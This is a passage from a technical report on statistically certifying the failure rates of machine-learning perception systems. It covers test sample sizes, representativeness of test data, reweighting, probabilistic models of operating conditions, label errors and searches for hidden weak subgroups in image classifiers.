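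Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a network, all with failure rates just over the limit, and tests each on 3/*p* new cases. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the probability that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the developer reports only the successful test, it looks like ordinary evidence at 95 percent confidence.

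A larger test can correct for repeated attempts if the developer reports how many there were. To keep the overall chance of a wrong acceptance below 5 percent, each of the 20 versions has to pass at a significance level of 0.25 percent, which takes about 6/*p* trials instead of 3/*p*. The developer can use the same test set for all 20 if nobody learns anything from each test except that the version failed, because the next version is then no better suited to those images than to any others.

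This protection disappears once engineers look at the images the network got wrong. If they add those images to the training data, or keep adjusting the network until it gets them right, it may pass the next test because it has learned the test set. The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that every test image is a new draw from the conditions of use, which is no longer true for this network. Its error rate on other wet signs at dusk could be the same as before, and the team would need a new set of images to find out.

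## How test data are argued to represent real operation

All the sample sizes so far assume that the test cases are drawn at random from the conditions of use. If they are not, the measured failure rate may be precise but wrong, and more tests of the same kind will not correct it. Developers therefore need a separate argument that their test data represent the conditions of use.

### Why a similar record is not enough

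In the earlier example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, the engineer assessing the software may not know about the input that switches the mode on. Suppose the software has run for 30 million hours without a failure, enough to support SIL 3, but the new customer's equipment sends that input once every 1,000 hours. The software will then fail about once every 1,000 hours, 10,000 times the permitted rate. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the past and future distributions of inputs to be "Not merely similar; but identical."

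Nobody can check literally that test data represent real operation. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to reuse an operating system with about 100 million logged hours. An operating system retains information for as long as it runs, so one input, in the statistical sense, is everything it receives between start-up and shutdown, including the timing. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice, so the log covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they could not see how anyone would show that future use will match it.

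Camera images pose the same problem, because two photographs of one sign almost never match in every pixel. Engineers instead compare categories of images, such as wet or dry and daylight or dusk. They have to assume that differences within a category do not matter much.

### Representativeness and completeness

Test data are representative to the extent that each kind of case occurs in the same proportion as in operation, and complete to the extent that they include every relevant kind of case, however rare. A developer with a limited budget has to trade one against the other. The table shows two ways to allocate 1,000 test images for the inland airport's sign detector, which fails in low sun and on wet surfaces at dusk.

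| Kind of image containing a sign | Detector's answer | Random sample, expected number | Equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, ordinary daylight | right | 700 | 167 |
| Dry, low sun behind the sign | wrong | 4 | 167 |
| Dry, dusk or night | right | 200 | 167 |
| Wet, daylight | right | 80 | 167 |
| Wet, dusk | wrong | 1 | 167 |
| Wet, night | right | 15 | 167 |
| **Measured failure rate** | | **0.5%** | **33%** |

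The random sample gives the correct failure rate on average, but it has a 37 percent chance of containing no wet sign at dusk. The team would need about 3,000 random images to be 95 percent sure of getting at least one. With equal numbers of images from each condition, the team is certain to discover both weaknesses, but the measured failure rate is 67 times too high.

Larger test sets reduce the conflict but don't remove it. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test on data that cover every real-world situation, and conclude that developers must limit the test data while still covering the critical inputs adequately.

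Engineers who test conventional software often favour completeness. In pairwise testing, for example, they choose a small set of tests that covers every combination of two conditions at least once. This works well when they intend to repair each fault they find, because one failed test is enough to start the repair, but the share of failed tests is not meant to estimate a failure rate.

### Reweighting the results

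A team can sometimes recover the right proportions after the test. The two testers in Wiesbrock's example, who reported 94 and 86 percent for the same cat and dog classifier, could each calculate the accuracy for cats and for dogs separately and weight the results by the German proportions. Both would then get the same answer:

(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%

The same correction turns the 33 percent in the table back into 0.5 percent. In general, if *u*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in operation and *f*ᵢ is the failure rate measured in that category, the estimated failure rate in operation is Σ *u*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ. An engineer can apply this formula to old test results by labelling each test case with its category, which Wiesbrock considers easier than collecting a new representative set.

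Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, and Wiesbrock warns that engineers must recalculate the significance of their results afterwards. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs has to base three sevenths of the estimate on only 100 images. The estimate is then only as precise as one from a random sample of about 335 images, so two thirds of the work is wasted. For the tester with 900 dogs, the equivalent random sample is about 465 images.

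Weighting cannot supply a missing failure rate, so the correction also requires at least one test in every category that occurs in use, and in practice many more. The test images of cats must also resemble the images recorded in use. If the testers used studio portraits and the customer's cameras record cats in hedges at night, the figure of 95 percent is wrong, and weighting it by 4/7 does not correct it.

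### Bounding the effect of a mismatch

Often an engineer knows how the test cases were distributed but has only a rough idea of the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work by Peter Bishop from 2002 on rescaling reliability bounds for a new operational profile. A simple bound of this kind follows from the sum above. Let *t*ᵢ be the share of test cases in category *i*, and let *k* be the largest value of *u*ᵢ/*t*ᵢ in any category. If the failure rate within each category is the same in the test as in use, then

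failure rate in use ≤ *k* × failure rate in the test

Suppose a team tests the sign detector inland and sells it to the coastal airport. Wet dusk accounts for 0.1 percent of images inland and 1.9 percent on the coast, a ratio of 19, and no other category has a larger ratio. The inland failure rate of 0.005 therefore implies a coastal rate of at most 0.095. The true coastal rate is 0.020, so the bound holds but is nearly five times the true rate. If approaches to a sign fall into the categories in the same proportions as images, the team would need 285,000 failure-free approaches inland, instead of 15,000, to support the same claim for the coast.

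The bound also shows how close to identical the test and operating distributions must be. A small mismatch is harmless if every category of input is nearly as common in the test as in use, measured as a ratio. The maintenance mode is dangerous because its triggering input never occurs in the operating record, which makes the ratio infinite even though the two distributions differ by only one input in a great many. To keep the bound finite, an engineer can set aside the categories missing from the test, estimate how often they will occur in use, and add that whole probability to the failure rate.

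A developer who does not know the proportions can require enough tests in each category separately. With 15,000 failure-free approaches in each of six categories, 90,000 in all, the claim of 2 failures in 10,000 holds for any mixture of the six. This is practical for six categories, but not for the thousands that a description of road traffic might contain.

### Recording real operation

The most direct way to get the proportions right is to record the system's surroundings in ordinary use. Delseny and colleagues define simple random sampling as sampling in which every observation in the population has the same chance of selection. For the taxiway system, a team could mount cameras on a random selection of aircraft for a year and keep the footage of every approach to a sign. The team would not have to list the relevant conditions beforehand, because wet concrete, faded paint, insects on the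 lens and even conditions that no engineer has thought of would appear about as often as they do in operation.

Recordings are rarely a random sample, because a company records where it has vehicles and drivers, and when the equipment works. Delseny and colleagues note that truly random selection may be impossible, and that the sampling has to allow for variation in place and time.

Recordings also come in clusters. Suppose a company makes 100 drives and keeps 1,000 images from each. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per drive and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two images from the same drive. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 100,000 images provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Another 100 drives would help much more than another 1,000 images from each of the original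 drives.

Experts can instead select cases by judgement, concentrating on unusual ones. Delseny and colleagues accept this as a valid way to study a specific phenomenon. It improves coverage, but the cases no longer appear in the same proportions as in real operation, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate without reweighting.

Delseny and colleagues borrow a method from ecology to decide when coverage is sufficient. In a forest survey, biologists plot the number of species found against the sampling effort and stop when the curve levels off. By the zero-failure rule, if the last 3,000 random images contained no new kind of condition, then new kinds make up less than one image in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. That bound is much less reassuring for an emergency brake than for a movie recommender.

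Delseny and colleagues are pessimistic about proving representativeness for images. They argue that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. They make a partial exception for tasks such as detecting breast cancer, where nearly 90,000 mammograms in one collection show the same part of the body under controlled conditions. These images vary mainly with known factors such as age, genetics and body size, so a team can sample by those factors. They think a similar approach is futile for video in an open environment unless the developer severely restricts the ODD. Developers can still detect some unrepresentative samples.

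The white paper's working group could not agree whether the training data must be representative too, or only the test data. Some members were willing to drop the requirement for training data. According to the white paper, this would remove one level of verification, and developers might discover weak training data late, when it is expensive to correct.

### Building a probability model of the ODD

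Wiesbrock's method uses an explicit model of the population in place of the missing knowledge about it. The model starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the ODD, their properties and their relations. *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* (Wiesbrock and Grossmann, 2024) explains that an ontology may be enough to check whether data are complete, but it lacks the information needed to prove that they are representative. The method adds that information. Wiesbrock's 2026 report develops the method for a driverless train that has to recognise signals and obstacles.

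An engineer first lists the entities in the operational design domain (ODD), such as track, weather, signals and road crossings, and divides each of their properties into a few classes. Track, for example, consists of three to seven sections, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. Each permitted combination of classes is an abstract test case, and together these test cases divide the ODD into categories that do not overlap.

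The engineer then records how often each class occurs, ignoring everything else. Weather services publish figures for rain and fog, and wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of distributions. In the example model, urban lines make up 10 percent of track and freight lines 40 percent. If no figures exist, the engineer may use a theoretical distribution or, as Wiesbrock does for several properties, treat all classes as equally likely.

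Test data should also reflect dependencies between conditions. For example, it does not snow in hot weather, and high-speed lines have few sharp curves. Suppose it snows 5 percent of the time and is cold 25 percent of the time. If a program sampled snow and temperature independently, three quarters of its snow scenes would be in warm weather. If it instead allowed snow only in cold scenes and included it in 20 percent of them, snow would still appear in 5 percent of all scenes and cold in 25 percent.

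For looser relationships, the engineer writes a rough function, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling. An algorithm finds the joint distribution that matches this function as closely as possible while keeping the individual frequencies. The engineer can add noise so that unusual combinations, such as fog with the sun high in the sky, occur occasionally. With this method, the engineer doesn't have to specify the probability of every class under every combination of the others, and the program can recalculate the probabilities when someone splits or merges a class.

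The program then draws abstract test cases at random from the model and turns each into a concrete scene. If the case specifies a "fast" vehicle, meaning 50 to 150 km/h, the program picks a speed from that range, say 87 km/h. A simulator renders the scene as an image and the network classifies it. A German railway research project tried this process in an exploratory trial with a rudimentary model.

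Testing stops when the sample is large enough for a result at the agreed significance. Let *p*₀ be the highest permitted failure rate and *p* the rate the developer expects, for example half of *p*₀. Wiesbrock gives the number of tests as

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here α is the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the risk of accepting one at the limit, and each *z* is the matching point on the normal curve. With both risks at 5 percent and *p* at half the limit, *n* is about 31.5/*p*₀. That is ten times as many tests as the zero-failure rule requires, but a system at half the limit now passes 95 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that is allowed to miss one in a million people on the tracks. By this formula, it would need about 31.5 million test scenes with a person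 in them.

The choice of error risks matters as much as the formula. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives an example in which a developer claims a failure rate of 5 percent, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. With α set at 0.2 and the power of the test at 0.8, the example requires 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. That limit is 5.5 percent of the tests, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5 percent, the upper end of the claimed range, has an even chance of passing. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the tester could allow only about 476 failures.

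### What the frequencies leave open

The frequencies of individual conditions do not determine how often the conditions occur together. Suppose surfaces are wet 10 percent of the time and it is dusk 5 percent of the time. Wet surfaces at dusk make up 0.5 percent of operation if the two conditions are independent, 0 percent if surfaces are never wet at dusk, and 5 percent if they always are. A detector that fails whenever surfaces are wet at dusk, and only then, could therefore have any failure rate from 0 to 5 percent, even if both individual frequencies are known exactly.

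In Wiesbrock's model, the engineer's rules and noise settings decide such questions. Wiesbrock suggests checking these rules and settings against data with tests of correlation or variance. This is feasible for common combinations, but rare ones may have very few observations. The published railway model is also explicitly simplified. Its vehicles move at constant speed within each time interval, and its cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing.

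Still, an explicit model is easier to criticise than a collection of recordings. A railway operator who knows that local trains often run through fog can check the model's figure for fog and object to it before testing starts. Wiesbrock proposes that customer and developer agree on the model as part of the requirements, so that both mean the same thing by "90 percent accurate in Germany".

### The experiments so far

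Wiesbrock and Großmann compared random sampling with combinatorial selection on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, using an existing object-detection network and a simple ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They selected test sets in which every combination of two, three or four properties occurred, kept the number of images the same, and repeated the selection at random. The combinatorial sets did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. As the coverage requirement rose from two properties to four, the sets became less like the training data.

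Another experiment used PETA, a collection of pedestrian images labelled with attributes such as clothing and age. A network trained on it had an accuracy of about 0.955 according to its developer. The researchers built test sets in five ways:

| How they selected the test images | Result compared with the developer's 0.955 |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally often | significantly different |
| Frequency of each attribute, counted in PETA | much closer |
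| Frequency of each attribute, estimated from web statistics and experience | about as close as with counted frequencies |
| Estimated frequencies plus dependencies between attributes | closer still |
| At random from PETA | the distribution behind the developer's figure |

Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) report the experiments in full in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* and conclude that the statistical properties of the test data significantly influence the results. The experiments support that conclusion well, and also suggest that rough estimates of frequency are much better than none.

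These results are weaker evidence that a probability model can represent a real street. The researchers drew the PETA test sets from the images used for training and judged success by agreement with 0.955, a figure from the same collection. If PETA contains too few people in the rain, a method that reproduces this figure also reproduces that defect. An overall accuracy near 95 percent also depends mostly on common cases. A probability model could get those right and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the rare combinations that dominate a failure rate of one in a million. Wiesbrock names an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

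### When failure rates vary within a category

The method depends on what Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis, which is that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a category. Engineers should keep dividing the categories until this holds. Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as is practical.

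When error rates vary within a category, the measured rate is still an unbiased estimate of the category's average if the test cases are random draws from real operation. It can be biased if a program chooses them by some other rule. Suppose a network misses 1 percent of vehicles moving at up to 120 km/h and 10 percent of faster ones. If the program picks "fast" speeds evenly between 50 and 150 km/h, it will measure a miss rate of 3.7 percent. If 80 percent of real vehicles in that category travel at more than 120 km/h, the true rate is 8.2 percent. The measured rate would then be less than half the true rate, even if the model had the exact frequency of fast vehicles.

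Engineers can test the hypothesis by splitting a category on a new property and comparing the failure rates of the two parts. A difference shows that the category needs dividing, but finding none shows only that this property does not matter much. Splitting also has a practical limit, because ten properties with four classes each already produce more than a million categories, most of which will contain no test case.

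When the failure rates do differ between categories, an engineer can use that to save tests. In stratified sampling, the engineer fixes the number of tests in each category and weights the results by frequency. The most efficient choice, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests proportional to

*u*ᵢ · √(*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ))

Suppose the sign detector missed half of the signs in low sun and on wet surfaces at dusk, and one in 10,000 elsewhere. Those two conditions make up 0.5 percent of images inland, but Neyman allocation would give them about 20 percent of the tests. The team would then need about a seventeenth as many images as a random sample to reach the same precision. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this approach, but their printed formula leaves out the square root. Without it, the allocation is exactly as precise as testing each category in proportion to its frequency.

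The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are before the test. To find out, Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest taking a preliminary random sample and assigning a small positive failure rate to categories that have shown no failures. A few hundred preliminary images would probably contain no wet sign at dusk.

Sometimes the customer needs a limit to hold for each category, not just on average. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss at most one person in 100 million (10⁻⁸). It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the groups are equally common, the average is about at the limit. Wiesbrock proposes requiring the same limit for each group and sampling the other conditions as they occur for that group. Under the zero-failure rule, this takes about 300 million tests per group.

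### Comparing two samples

An engineer can check whether a test set and fresh recordings could have come from the same distribution. Wiesbrock and Großmann list standard tests for the balance of data, including the chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected. If 200 of 1,000 test images show wet conditions but only 96 of a similar number of fresh recordings do, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, and the engineer should reweight the results or collect more data.

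A test that finds no difference is much harder to interpret, because the samples may have been too small to reveal one. Suppose wet dusk makes up 0.1 percent of the test set and 0.2 percent of real operation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the engineer needs about 23,500 independent images in each sample. If the proportions were one and two in a million, each sample would need about 23.5 million. The zero-failure rule requires 3 million tests to support a failure rate of one in a million, so checking the proportions of conditions this rare can require more images than testing the failure rate itself.

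The images also need categories before anyone can count them. Delseny and colleagues point out that comparing distributions makes sense only in a space where the measurements have meaning, which raw pixels do not provide. A chi-squared test on weather and time of day can't detect that one sample has more standing water on the concrete if nobody has labelled the water.

### Categories taken from the network

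*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen, 2023) derives its classes of images from the trained network instead of from a description of the world. The network detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of small changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's output along the way. Each class counts as correct or as a particular kind of error. Only classes in which the network misses an obstacle are dangerous. If it reports an obstacle on an empty track, the train stops unnecessarily, and if it classifies a cow as a car, the train still stops.

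The team then tests the network on batches of randomly selected images. Each batch must be large enough to contain at least one image from every known class. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of cereal a person must buy to get every toy in a series. If a batch lacks a class, the team increases the batch size and regroups the images, so no test is wasted. If an image belongs to no known class, the team must enlarge the batches and continue testing.

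The residual probability of a dangerous error is the sum of the probabilities of the known dangerous classes, plus the probability of meeting an undiscovered class. Peleska and colleagues cautiously treat every undiscovered class as dangerous.

They had to invent the figures for their worked example, because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 possibilities. With three classes for each, there are 165 dangerous classes and 165 that cause needless stops. Each group accounts for 2 percent of images. A batch would need 52,617 images on average to contain every class, and in their trials 90,000 were always enough. Five such batches, 450,000 images in total, give an upper limit of about 0.021 on the rate of overlooked obstacles, at 99.9 percent confidence. (The surrounding design can tolerate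 a rate of around 0.04, because several redundant channels check for obstacles.)

The advantage of the batches is that they check coverage. They do not make the estimate more precise, since a simple count of errors over all 450,000 images would give a slightly lower limit. If 450,000 random images reveal no new class, the zero-failure rule puts the combined probability of all unknown classes below about 7 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. Gleirscher and colleagues had proposed the same kind of test for obstacles that the network does not recognise because it has not learned their class.

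This avoids much of the argument over which weather conditions or track features to list. The images must still be representative, because the calculation holds only if they are drawn at random from what the trains will meet. Obstacles on railway lines are rare, so half a million independent examples would probably have to come from simulation or altered photographs, and somebody would have to decide how often each type occurs. Wiesbrock objects that the Bremen method assumes complete and representative data and so cannot reveal a bias in them. Wiesbrock and Großmann add that the method worked on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, but that the classes may be unmanageable for complex scenes.

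### Labels and unlisted features

All these methods compare the network's answers with labels, and they rely on those labels being correct. Ladkin and Littlewood require that somebody notice every failure. For image data, this means that annotators must correctly label every image the network gets wrong.

Annotators are most likely to overlook a sign when the network misses it too, since glare that hides the sign from the network may also hide it from a person looking at the same picture. If annotators overlook half of the signs that the network misses, the recorded failure rate is half the true one. The sign detector would then need 30,000 approaches without a recorded miss, instead of 15,000, to support the same claim.

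Reviewing the failures can make this worse. Teams re-examine images on which the network and the label disagree, and they often find that the label was wrong. Correcting it removes an apparent failure. Nobody re-examines the images on which the network and the annotator made the same mistake, so the remaining label errors all make the network look better than it is.

A separate record of what is in the scene can solve this problem. An airport has a map of its signs, so engineers can work out from the aircraft's position which sign should be in view, whether or not anyone can see it. A simulator can also record what it puts in each scene, and Wiesbrock and Großmann count this as an advantage of generated test cases. A team that uses a simulator has to trust that rendered glare affects the network as real glare does.

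The list of features is harder to check than the labels. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical application whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The application had no need to know its location, and the developer had deliberately avoided any function known to use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A model of its operating conditions would probably not have included GPS interference, because everybody involved believed it was irrelevant. Random recordings of real operation would have included it only if somebody had used a jammer nearby during recording.

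## Systematic errors that representative testing misses

Suppose a developer avoids all these mistakes: the test cases are a true random sample of operation, every label is correct, and the calculation is right. The resulting bound still limits only the average failure rate. It contains no information about which conditions cause the failures or which people meet those conditions.

### One case in 10,000

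Take a condition that occurs in one case in 10,000 and always makes the network fail, while the network handles everything else correctly. The probability that 10,000 random tests contain no example of it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of the teams that ran such a test would therefore see no failures. By the zero-failure rule, they would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is correct because the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

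Suppose the network detects pedestrians in a town of 10,000 people, each of whom crosses in front of one of its cars once a day. On average, it misses one person a day. If the misses were spread randomly among residents, each would have about a 3.6 percent chance of being missed at least once in a year. But if the network fails only on the reflective canopy of one woman's mobility scooter, it misses her every day.

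A missed detection doesn't always cause an accident, since another sensor may detect the woman or she may get out of the way. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision, she has a 31 percent chance of being hit within a year. If the misses were spread randomly among residents, with the same average failure rate, each resident's chance would be about 1 in 27,000.

### Whether concentrated risk is acceptable

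One argument for treating the two cases alike is that the expected number of collisions is the same, so a regulator who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. Someone who did not know which resident they were would also face the same odds in both. Work on a rare condition may prevent fewer injuries than the same work on a common one.

But residents do know who they are. The woman on the scooter bears all the risk of a system that benefits the whole town, and that risk doesn't even out over her lifetime. Wet dusk is different because most people are out in it sometimes. Concentrated errors are also often easier to reduce once found. A developer who learned about the canopy could photograph similar scooters and retrain the network, so it would be hard to argue that the remaining risk was already as low as reasonably practicable.

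The objection is stronger when the errors fall on a group that already gets worse treatment. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites research in which skin-lesion classifiers did noticeably worse on darker skin, which was underrepresented in their training data. A good average result would be little comfort to patients with darker skin, who would have no way of knowing that it did not apply to them.

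The EU's rule that a vehicle must not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario offers some protection, but that protection is only as detailed as the manufacturer's list of scenarios. The National Academies committee wants researchers to build test collections that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below the tolerable level for every mixture of scenarios within a range. If that range includes a mixture of only one scenario, the risk must be below that level in that scenario alone.

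These arguments support limiting the risk to each group as well as the average risk. To apply a limit to each group, developers have to know which groups to examine.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that looks for pneumothorax and 13 other conditions in chest X-rays. The network was trained on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

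The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The network had probably learned to use the drain as evidence of the disease. Drains appeared in 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so those cases dominated the overall result and made it most misleading for patients without a drain. Those patients most needed a diagnosis, because patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

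Another network in the same paper detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1 percent of 643 fractures, but only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). By these figures it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13 percent of the total.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, which do not always match the information developers have about each image. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for subgroups without using patient information. They trained networks on images from one collection, about 39,000 for each of three lung conditions, and tested them on that collection and three others.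 They calculated how much of each test image's signal lay in fine detail and how much in broad shapes, then grouped images with similar profiles.

The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, in some cases nearly twice as much, so chance alone does not explain the overall variation. Images with unusual profiles often had much worse results, although in two of the comparisons they had better ones. The evidence for any particular weak group is limited, because the worst of several groups will look bad partly by chance. Halimi and colleagues could not readily attribute the variation between groups to visible or demographic differences, so a radiologist who reviewed the errors might not have noticed these groups.

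Pedestrian detection shows a similar pattern. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for subgroups of pedestrians that three publicly available networks missed unusually often, excluding pedestrians who appeared very small. On BDD100k, a collection of American driving scenes, one network missed about 5.7 percent of pedestrians overall but an estimated 22 percent of those in a subgroup that made up 14 percent of the total. On Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, another missed about 1.5 percent overall but an estimated 10 percent in a subgroup that made up 9 percent. The third, tested on railway scenes, performed badly, with an estimated miss rate of 100 percent in one subgroup.

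Partial concealment, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak subgroups on the two road datasets. The skin colour finding is less secure on Cityscapes because a program assigned the labels, and a manual check of 60 images suggested that only about 55 percent of its "dark" labels there were correct.

### How automated searches work

To find weak subgroups, experts can list subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, or they can review the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did. Both take a great deal of skilled work, so researchers have built programs to do part of it.

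Some programs group images by the numbers a neural network computes from them, then look for groups with many errors. This relies on similar images producing similar numbers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the chest X-rays. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in a group with many errors and 84 percent of the images in one with few errors. A radiologist comparing the groups would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

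Other programs start with a written list of attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues took attributes such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and degree of concealment from descriptions of the operational design domain. They used CLIP, a general-purpose network that matches images with text, to label each pedestrian with them. A search program then examined every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranked the resulting subgroups by size and error rate. In most of the experiments, it kept only subgroups with at least 1.5 times the average error rate.

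CLIP makes mistakes, and they can hide a weakness by mixing the two groups. Suppose a share *q*₁ of its "hat" labels and a share *q*₀ of its "no hat" labels are correct. Let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the error rates of the network under test on images with each label. The true error rate for people with hats is then

*t*₁ = (*q*₀*e*₁ − (1 − *q*₁)*e*₀) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

For example, if 60 percent of the "hat" labels and 98 percent of the "no hat" labels are correct, and the measured error rates are 38 percent and 3 percent, the true error rate for people with hats is about 62 percent.

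The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the network under test, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. They checked the correction on celebrity portraits with human labels, using a network that often classified people in hats as objects. For women in hats, the correction raised the measured error rate from 38 percent to 61 percent, still below the 69 percent based on human labels. For people with a hat and no beard, it raised the rate from 33 percent to 69 percent, well above the 51 percent based on human labels. A developer could use such estimates to decide what to investigate, but they are too inaccurate to support a claim about a small failure rate.

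### How often the searches find real weaknesses

To measure how well a search works, researchers need a network whose weak subgroups they already know, so they often create the weaknesses through the training data. In a collection called Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so networks trained on it tend to make mistakes on birds shown against the less common background for their type.

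Konforti and colleagues compared search methods on four such collections. For each known weak subgroup, they took the best-matching group a method had found and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the subgroup. The table gives the average share. The first five methods searched the errors of an ordinary network.

| Search method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
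|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE, the paper's own method, did best, but it works only with networks that first predict named features, such as a bird's size, and then base their answers on them. Somebody has to supply those features, and the search may miss a weakness that none of them describes.

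It also showed that a known subgroup may be too broad to reveal some systematic errors. The network classified about 80 percent of landbirds on water correctly. One set of errors involved medium-sized landbirds, apparently because about 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the collection were waterbirds.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of search, which engineers at Apple tried on object detection. A language model proposed descriptions of difficult cases, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Another model scored how well each object fitted each description, and the program kept a description if errors became more frequent as the score rose. For comparison, three computer vision researchers had defined 21 weak subgroups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling the images for these and a similar set for another task. The program found 90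 percent of the subgroups, and 74 percent of its 102 descriptions matched one of them. HiBug2, another method, found 71 percent of the subgroups, but only 36 percent of its 3,666 descriptions matched one.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a new product. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the defined subgroups with the correct answer, which removed unrelated mistakes that could have misled the program. They also judged the matches with the same language model that had helped write the descriptions. Still, one discovery proved useful. When they retrained a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles, its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

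The two papers report very different scores for Domino. Zhang and colleagues list 1.00 on Waterbirds, nearly twice the figure in the table. A likely reason is that the standard Waterbirds validation set contains many birds with the wrong background, whereas Konforti and colleagues drew theirs from the training images, where such birds are rare. If so, searches do worst on a representative sample with few examples of the weak subgroup, which is the situation that matters most here.

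People also have to interpret what some of these programs find. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those images than on that kind of object in general. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51 percent were correct. The figure was 73 percent for groups found by Domino, 49 percent for groups found by a program called PlaneSpot, and 35 percent for random collections of errors.

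A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The program had selected images with errors, so a student might see 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the detector got wrong and conclude that it can't recognise broccoli on pizza, even if it does well on most other photographs of it. Developers therefore need to check each suspected weakness on new images.

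Small subgroups remain the hardest to find. Gannamaneni and colleagues reported worst subgroups for the three pedestrian detectors that each contained at least 8 percent of the pedestrians. If a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 images, a team needs about 157,000 random images to be 95 percent sure of having at least ten examples for a program to group.

### When the conditions change

Even a large and well-understood subgroup can raise the error rate if it becomes more common after release, because training favours the cases that were common before. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mostly military veterans or people from rural areas. This change in subgroup frequency is one form of distribution shift, and engineers can correct for it by reweighting if they know the new proportions.

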